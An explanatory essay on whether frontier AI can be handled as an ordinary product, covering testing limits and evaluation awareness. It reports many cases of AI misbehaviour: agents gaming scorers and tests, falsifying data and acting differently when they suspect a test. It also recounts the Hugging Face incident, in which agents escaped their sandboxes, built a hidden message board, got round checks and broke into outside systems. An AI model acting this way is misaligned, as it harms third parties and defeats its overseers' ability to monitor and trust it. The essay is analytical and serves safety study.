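# Is frontier AI still developed like an ordinary product, or does it need special caution?

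## What an ordinary product cycle assumes

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract, answer a medical question and hold a conversation. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most people know them through the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies sell these models much as other firms sell software. They announce a version, release it, watch what customers do with it, and bring out a better one some months later.

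People disagree about whether frontier AI should be handled like an ordinary product. Some researchers hold that AI, however important it becomes, is a technology like electricity or the internet, and that the usual practices of testing, selling, regulating and repairing will be enough to manage it. Others, including the heads of some AI companies, want special caution, meaning duties or restraints that go beyond those on ordinary software and that bind a developer before anyone has shown harm. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the usual practices are and why people accept them.

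### A phone app and six assumptions

In an ordinary product cycle, a maker designs, builds, tests, releases, observes and repairs a product, and learns mainly from what happens after release. For a phone app that shows bus times, a small team writes a specification of what the app should do, and programmers build it. Testers try it on a dozen kinds of phone, with the network switched off, and with a bus route that no longer exists. The company then releases it through an app store, and users find faults the testers missed, such as a crash when the phone's language is Portuguese, or times that are an hour out on the day the clocks change. Users complain, a programmer finds the faulty line, and the company releases a patch the same week.

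A lot of faulty software reaches the public this way. People don't mind much because the harm it does before it is fixed is small, such as making someone miss a bus. The harm stays small because six assumptions hold.

1. Testing shows what the product will do. The testers cannot try everything, but an app that works on twelve phones will mostly work on the thirteenth.
2. Harm begins at release. Until then the app sits on the company's own machines and can hurt nobody outside.
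3. Correction keeps up with change. The team can repair last month's fault before next month's version brings worse ones.
4. Spread is gradual. A few thousand people install the app before a few million do, and app stores let a developer send an update to a small percentage of users first.
5. Failures stay local. A wrong time in Leeds does not stop the buses in Lyon.
6. The maker can withdraw a bad product. It can pull the app from the store and switch off the server that feeds it.

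None of these assumptions holds perfectly, even for technology that everyone considers ordinary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give several examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One input in the tests was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool scored well partly by picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made. That information wasn't available when the tool had to predict sepsis before a diagnosis. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically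 in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

Failures can also spread. In the 2000s, computer worms spread from machine to machine because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Automated trading may have contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading automatically.

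A single counterexample proves little about AI because the assumptions back one another up. Epic's tests misled the company, but doctors could compare the alarms with the patients in front of them, and a hospital could stop using the tool. The ordinary cycle is much less reliable when several assumptions fail in the same product, so that a fault testing missed also does harm early, spreads widely, or stays in circulation after its maker has noticed it.

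### Three regimes, all of them normal

Societies regulate some ordinary products more strictly than others, and they regulate software the least. Developers usually don't need the state's permission to publish an app, and the law deals with harm afterwards through refunds, lawsuits and fines.

Drugs and aircraft need approval before sale. An American drug company has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration before giving a new drug to people, and again before selling it. According to an article in Lawfare, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane before it flies, and further rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it, how passengers must behave and where it may land. Makers and regulators still learn from side-effect reports and crash investigations, but they try to catch the deadly faults first, though they don't always succeed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big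 AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how Boeing hid the 737 Max's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

Nuclear plants and high-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs, need a licence before work begins because they can cause harm before any product is released. A virus, for example, can escape from a laboratory that makes no product. In the United States, a utility needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it starts building a reactor, and a laboratory must register with the federal government before it may hold the pathogens on an official list. Scientists have sometimes held back voluntarily for the same reason. Homeland Security News Wire credits the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the then new DNA techniques, with helping to keep research from advancing faster than people's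 understanding of its risks.

The safety rules for a product also change over time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that in the early decades of the car, nobody thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility. Steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation all went through periods in which firms competed by skimping on safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. Having to show test results to a regulator before selling a model would be a large departure for a software firm but familiar to a drug company. A claim that AI has broken with normal practice, or that a proposed rule would, therefore needs to specify which practice.

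In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate but have not yet demonstrated. It limits the freedom of someone other than the wrongdoer, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example by emergency decree. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification they ask for. A rule can have the first mark and still be part of normal government. Drug approval and reactor licensing both guard against anticipated harm, yet people now consider them normal, largely because legislatures set them up in the usual way and the burden falls on the firm that creates the hazard.

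### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the standard formulation of the choice between acting early and acting late in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people need to know about them and be able to change the technology, but these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can control the technology but know too little about its harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

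The effects of a new technology are hard to know early, even for people who try. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects show only once people have built it into products, spread it and come to depend on it.

The ordinary product cycle is one way to cope with the dilemma. The bus company does not need to foresee the clock fault, because it can still repair the app cheaply when the fault appears. Approval and licensing suit cases where late repair is impossible or too expensive, but they require proof at a stage when it is hard to get.

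Collingridge's own remedies mostly aim to keep decisions correctable. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his work. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing designs whose performance suffers little from error. He thought a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. He also thought that knowledge of similar past decisions can help people avoid big mistakes before they know much about a new technology. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether electricity, cars and the internet are similar enough to AI to provide such lessons.

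### How developers make and use a frontier model

A programmer wrote the instructions that the bus app follows, but nobody writes a frontier model's behaviour that way. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Anyone who has the weights and the computers to run them has a working copy of the model.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers gather a huge body of text and other data, cut it into small pieces, and have the model predict each piece from the ones before it. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is high and large when *p* is low. An automatic procedure shifts all the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the average error, and repeats this over an enormous number of pieces, for weeks or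 months, on specialised chips in data centres. The developers choose the data and the size of the model, but they find out what it has learned by trying it afterwards.

Reinforcement learning comes later. Developers set the model tasks, such as repairing a broken program, and let it make many attempts. A grader, which may be a set of automatic checks, a person or another model, scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns whatever earns a high score, which is not always what the developers intended. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions a boat-racing program that learned to circle one spot indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, instead of heading for the finishing line. Alignment means how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

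Much of this later training aims to produce agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. An agent needs a scaffold, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as the layer of code, prompts and tooling that lets a model act by itself. They give Anthropic's Claude Code as an example. Unlike a half-finished bus app, an agent still in training may run programs and issue commands by itself, normally inside a computer environment that its developers have tried to seal off.

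Before release, developers test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and add safeguards such as filters on what users may ask. Often they are already using it inside the company (internal deployment) to write code and help with research, including research on its successor. At release, the company may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, in which case it can alter the model or switch it off. It may instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, and then it cannot recall the copies.

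Fixing a model also differs from fixing ordinary software. A programmer who finds a fault in the bus app can correct the line that causes it. If a model lies to users, no single line is responsible, so its developer has to train it further or put more filters around it, then test it again in case the change has caused another problem.

Training a model is separate from running a finished one, which engineers call inference. The difference matters for proposals to slow AI down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use the chatbots they have. One group of researchers wants to build the distinction into hardware. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them describe chips that would run existing models efficiently but be of no practical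 use for training new ones.

### The main positions

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal technology as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough. Their central claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less when companies develop it. Firms, professions and regulators can intervene at many steps between a new ability in the laboratory and a large effect on the world, and Narayanan told Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he expects the process to take decades. They argue that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before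 anyone trusted it with major ones. They leave military AI out of the analysis. They also think that rules made in advance suit AI badly because its risks are hard to establish before deployment, and they prefer to strengthen society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. In September 2025, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they added that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the work that produces more capable AI.

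In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander and his co-authors say they think that within two to ten years AI systems will make most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology irrelevant. They also think companies are less careful than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. They cite the chatbot Grok, which spent hours calling itself "MechaHitler" after what they describe as an untested update, and which soon went back into service. They accept that monitoring and access controls are useful while AI stays near human ability, but expect these measures to fail against a system much more capable than its overseers. The two sides are closer on policy. Both favour transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports, and Alexander's group considers its opponents about 75% allies.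 Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that the reply mostly does not address their argument, because even a self-improving AI would face outside obstacles that it could not remove by improving its own design.

A person can agree with each camp on a different subject. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the normal-technology essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts its account of the economy, where employment has held up even in jobs that looked easy to automate, but rejects its account of risk, because models develop abilities that their makers did not foresee.

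Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to slow development without stopping it. He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in whatever rules follow, though he is also asking for limits on his own firm. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and researchers could learn little from them about the dangers. He now favors slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, by his account since about the summer of 2026, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Under his proposal, which he calls "pacing", companies would slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and firms and governments would coordinate.

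### What "already" requires

The claim that frontier AI already no longer fits the ordinary product cycle is about existing systems, so the evidence for it has to be something a model did in a test, in training, inside a company or in use by customers.

Amodei's essay mixes evidence from past events with forecasts. The attack on Hugging Face happened, though he grants that it hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. His fear that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months is a forecast, as is the AI Futures Project's figure of two to ten years. Likewise, the other camp's expectation that AI will change the world over decades does not show that the ordinary product cycle is working now.

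Forecasts can still justify caution. Governments require licenses even for reactors that have never leaked. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early 2020 some commentators treated a pandemic as too speculative to prepare for, because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread everywhere as it had in Wuhan. Narayanan and Kapoor object in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are a poor basis for restricting anyone, because they rest on no comparable past events and differ between forecasters by orders of magnitude. This disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty, and the record of existing systems won't settle it.

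An incident bears on the question when it shows one of the six assumptions failing in a way that the usual repairs did not contain, and when it is clear which practice it departs from, whether that of app stores, drug regulation or reactor licensing. A chatbot giving bad advice does not count, because it shows only that software has faults, which is already known.

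## What testing can establish before a model is used

The testers of the bus app can check it against a specification. If the specification requires a warning whenever a bus is more than five minutes late, they can give the app data for a late bus and see whether the warning appears. For small programs where a mistake would have very serious consequences, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the code does what the specification requires in every case.

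A frontier model has no specification in this sense. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the flagship model it released in September, the company trained the model on many examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply. But the model's behaviour comes from its billions of weights, and nobody can read through them to confirm that the model complies.

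Developers have to give the model one task after another and observe what it does, so their tests cover a sample of its behaviour. In December 2026 OpenAI wrote that it wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test", according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

### Ten thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer worries that a model might delete a customer's files without asking. The developer runs the model on *n* independent tasks and sees no such deletion. If the true rate of the behaviour is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that leaves a 5% chance of a clean record, the developer sets (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* when *p* is small. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians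 call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 deletions over a million uses. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. The developer would need three million clean trials to lower the limit to one deletion in a million uses.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra were large by the standards of the field. The company took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its programming tool, and had the new model redo the last step of each. An automatic monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave no 4s, which would mean that the model was acting on a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as about 55 in a million tasks. The monitor gave 34 grades of 3, or about 630 in a million tasks, for behaviour such as deleting cloud data without approval or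 disabling a monitoring system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 grades of 3 on the same tasks.

The rule also assumes that the monitor catches the behaviour whenever it occurs. If it catches only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The trials also have to resemble real use, because ten thousand runs of one scenario are little evidence of what happens in another. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 1,700 in a million. When the prompt included an explanation of the harm false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. A tester who had only those 20,000 runs would have put the limit at 150 in a million, less than a tenth of the rate under the other prompt.

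After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company built a test from extremely hard hacking exercises. It planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In its launch post, OpenAI told customers that Astra had gone beyond its authorised scope in "0% of cases".

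The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident during a hard security exercise. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Everything in the exercise was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much Astra's suspicion of this affected its behaviour. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's warning that a model isn't shown to be reliable just because no failures were observed.

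Some users also deliberately look for rare failures. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases. If each attempt had the 0.21% chance of success that OpenAI's figure implies, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. Ordinary users can also lead a model into situations its testers never tried, as happened in long conversations with Bing's Sydney. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests miss behaviour that appears only as a conversation develops.

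### Models that recognise a test

Testers can assume that most products behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and counting how often it mentions a test.

The clues that a model is being tested are often mundane. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work by Needham and colleagues, who found that these clues can include test jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. OpenAI also lists made-up data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company thinks each generation of models notices more, so a test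 that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's test runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for the work, Apollo does not regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

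Counting how often a model mentions being tested probably underestimates how often it recognizes a test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, found that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. The newsletter Transformer points out that Astra writes less reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate may be higher than measured.

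Test recognition matters mainly because models may behave differently once they recognise a test. Anthropic saw "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a later model, Claude Fable 5.2. In a small experiment, peralice gave the model a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

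A broader study, mostly of older models, supports the same conclusion. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes how researchers in India made ten models choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored than when told they would not be. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

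These experiments suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, but OpenAI has found the opposite. In November 2026 its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied a test in which a model meets a barrier it ought to respect, such as a message denying access. They compared how six models behaved in the test and in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

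Success seems to have depended on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample. Still, if the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

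Comparisons between two models are more reliable. When OpenAI reran its employees' Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task where either model mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer grades of 3 than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol at this kind of work, though it can't rule out that the models sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

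### Scores beyond the end of the scale

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes one of the field's best-known metrics, the time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. From the results, METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Researchers use this figure to track how fast AI is improving.

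In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a figure, because the estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

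| How METR scores a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual practice) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each of these choices has problems. Scoring a cheating run as a failure implies that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Scoring it as a success treats finding a loophole as the skill being tested. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is also far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. If the longest tasks take a person about a day, they can't be used to tell whether a model could do a week's work or two months' work. METR does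 not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

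Other tests have also become too easy for recent models. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests for prompt injection because models get nearly everything right, and it has replaced some of its standard safety tests with harder ones for much the same reason. Once every new model scores close to 100%, a test can still detect a model that has become worse, but it can't show how much better one model is than another.

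### Exam results and laboratory results

A test may also measure something other than what people care about, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this showed very little about whether it could practise law. The exam tests how well people remember and apply legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. They say the only sure way to find out whether an AI application is useful is to build it and try it with professionals in realistic conditions.

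Biology especially needs that kind of trial, because leading models beat experts on written tests about laboratory procedures, and governments and AI companies worry that the models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores on written tests translate into success in the laboratory.

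Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

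Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete them with AI and 12% without. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think beginners may lack the knowledge to spot a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

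AI may still have made a difference in the trial. In the AI group, 68.8% kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although chance could explain the gap. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

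In this case, the written tests made AI look more dangerous than it was when beginners used it. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about test scores, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, since newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. Trials like this are the most convincing kind of test, but they are slow. This one ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper came out in February 2026.

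### Thompson's argument from emergence

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, grants that "safety chaos" and arms races between attackers and defenders are normal for a new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his case for calling AI's risks abnormal in their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their summary, Thompson argues that every general-purpose technology creates risks that are hard to foresee from past patterns, and that AI's risks are harder still to foresee because they emerge from abilities that even its builders didn't know about. He concludes that a government can't rely on makers to know which products are dangerous, so it may have to stop companies from selling some of them.

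OpenAI found one such ability in GPT-6 Astra, which can control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than earlier models could. The company doesn't want this, because it reads the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. It is fairly confident that it did not reward the ability directly, and is still investigating where the ability came from.

Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is about whether Thompson's remedy would work. They address unpredictability more directly in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they argue that powerful technologies, such as cars and social media, have always had unpredictable effects because those effects depend on how people use them. With chatbots, most observers did not foresee how many people would take up AI companions, and the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not happened. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks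 surprise alone makes AI special, but it doesn't fully answer Thompson. Early carmakers did not foresee suburbs, but they knew roughly how fast their cars could go. Thompson is worried about developers who lack that kind of basic knowledge of what their models can do.

Drugs are a closer comparison. Chemists know a drug's exact structure but can't predict from it everything the drug will do in the human body, so companies test it on samples of people. The rule of three also applies here. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in a thousand. Doctors discover some rare side effects only after a drug is on sale. Engineers also test large computer programs by sampling, because the programs have far more possible states than anyone can test. Sampling without fully understanding the product is normal in medicine and in much of engineering.

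A product that fails after passing its tests may still be ordinary. Epic's sepsis tool failed in hospitals because of a flaw in its test data. Narayanan and Kapoor say such errors are hard to catch in complex models, and they expect auditing methods to improve. A careful outsider who knew what data Epic had used could have found this flaw, and the tool would have kept making the same mistake no matter how often anyone tested it.

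### A product that responds to its tests

Evaluation awareness has no equivalent in drug trials, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested, but there is at least one precedent among ordinary products. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test was running. Outside researchers had found that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, and the company could remove it. A model, however, can acquire the same kind of behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and there is no separate piece of code to remove.

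A good test result is harder to interpret for an AI model than for a drug, because the model may be hiding its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders can't settle this with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

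So far there is more evidence that models can deceive their testers than that they do so unprompted. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test, the model did so without alerting monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade.

Testing can still establish that a model can do something, because one confirmed success is enough. OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour in other models. According to Infobae, these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work, and making up records without telling the user. A search like this can't show how often the behaviour happens in real use, but developers can act on what it finds. OpenAI shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, based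 on internal tests. To estimate how often a model misbehaves, OpenAI also watches its models during training and in everyday work inside the company, where the tasks are real and a model that misbehaves can do real damage.

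## Harm during training, testing and internal use

While the bus app is on the company's own machines, its faults can affect only the testers. Narayanan and Kapoor assume something similar about AI in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they write that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly affect AI's impact, even if researchers could speed it up at will.

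"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from building a product with it and from getting people to use the product. Much of its case depends on the claim that something slows AI down at each of the later stages. For example, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much driving developers could add in each round. A business can't easily let a customer service agent learn from mistakes that cost money. In each case, a customer, an employer or a regulator decides how far to trust the system, but nobody outside the company developing a model makes that decision while the model is still being trained or tested.

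In their reply to Thompson, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had already made an exception for attackers, who can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Against attackers, they rely on better defences instead of slow adoption. But in the main incidents of 2026, developers were training and testing their own models, with no customer or criminal involved, when the models broke into other people's computers.

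### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on several models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a bit of data that proves the break-in worked. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, without internet access. OpenAI had left out the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping hackers, to measure the models' full ability.

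According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some tasks were impossible, because nobody could exploit the weakness that the agent was supposed to use. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they turned a software service that the sandboxes shared into a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. They pooled discoveries, divided up the work and got out onto the internet.

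About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what they accessed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Before that, an agent had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Other agents targeted OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

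The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and they spent most of their joint effort trying to get round that check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include. Wijk and colleagues, who later analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, think the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Early coverage, such as an article in Fortune (2026), had described it as a hunt for answers.

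Their investigation is the best independent evidence about the attack, but it was limited. They spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

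### Ten weeks of warnings

According to OpenAI's two accounts, the behaviour behind the attack began in May, on more routine work. During training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent couldn't open the files because it had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent tried to get out of its sandbox and failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a file of protein data and left a note in the shared software service in case a different agent had a copy.

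| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another | OpenAI reports no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet from sandboxes meant to block it | A team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | An alarm went off, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
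| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it stopped working | Staff took it offline, cancelled credentials and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet | Staff restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | An alarm led staff to the agents, and OpenAI announced its role |

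The alarm that exposed the agents came 68 days after the first note. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. The company says the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board, although one of its teams had seen activity there in May.

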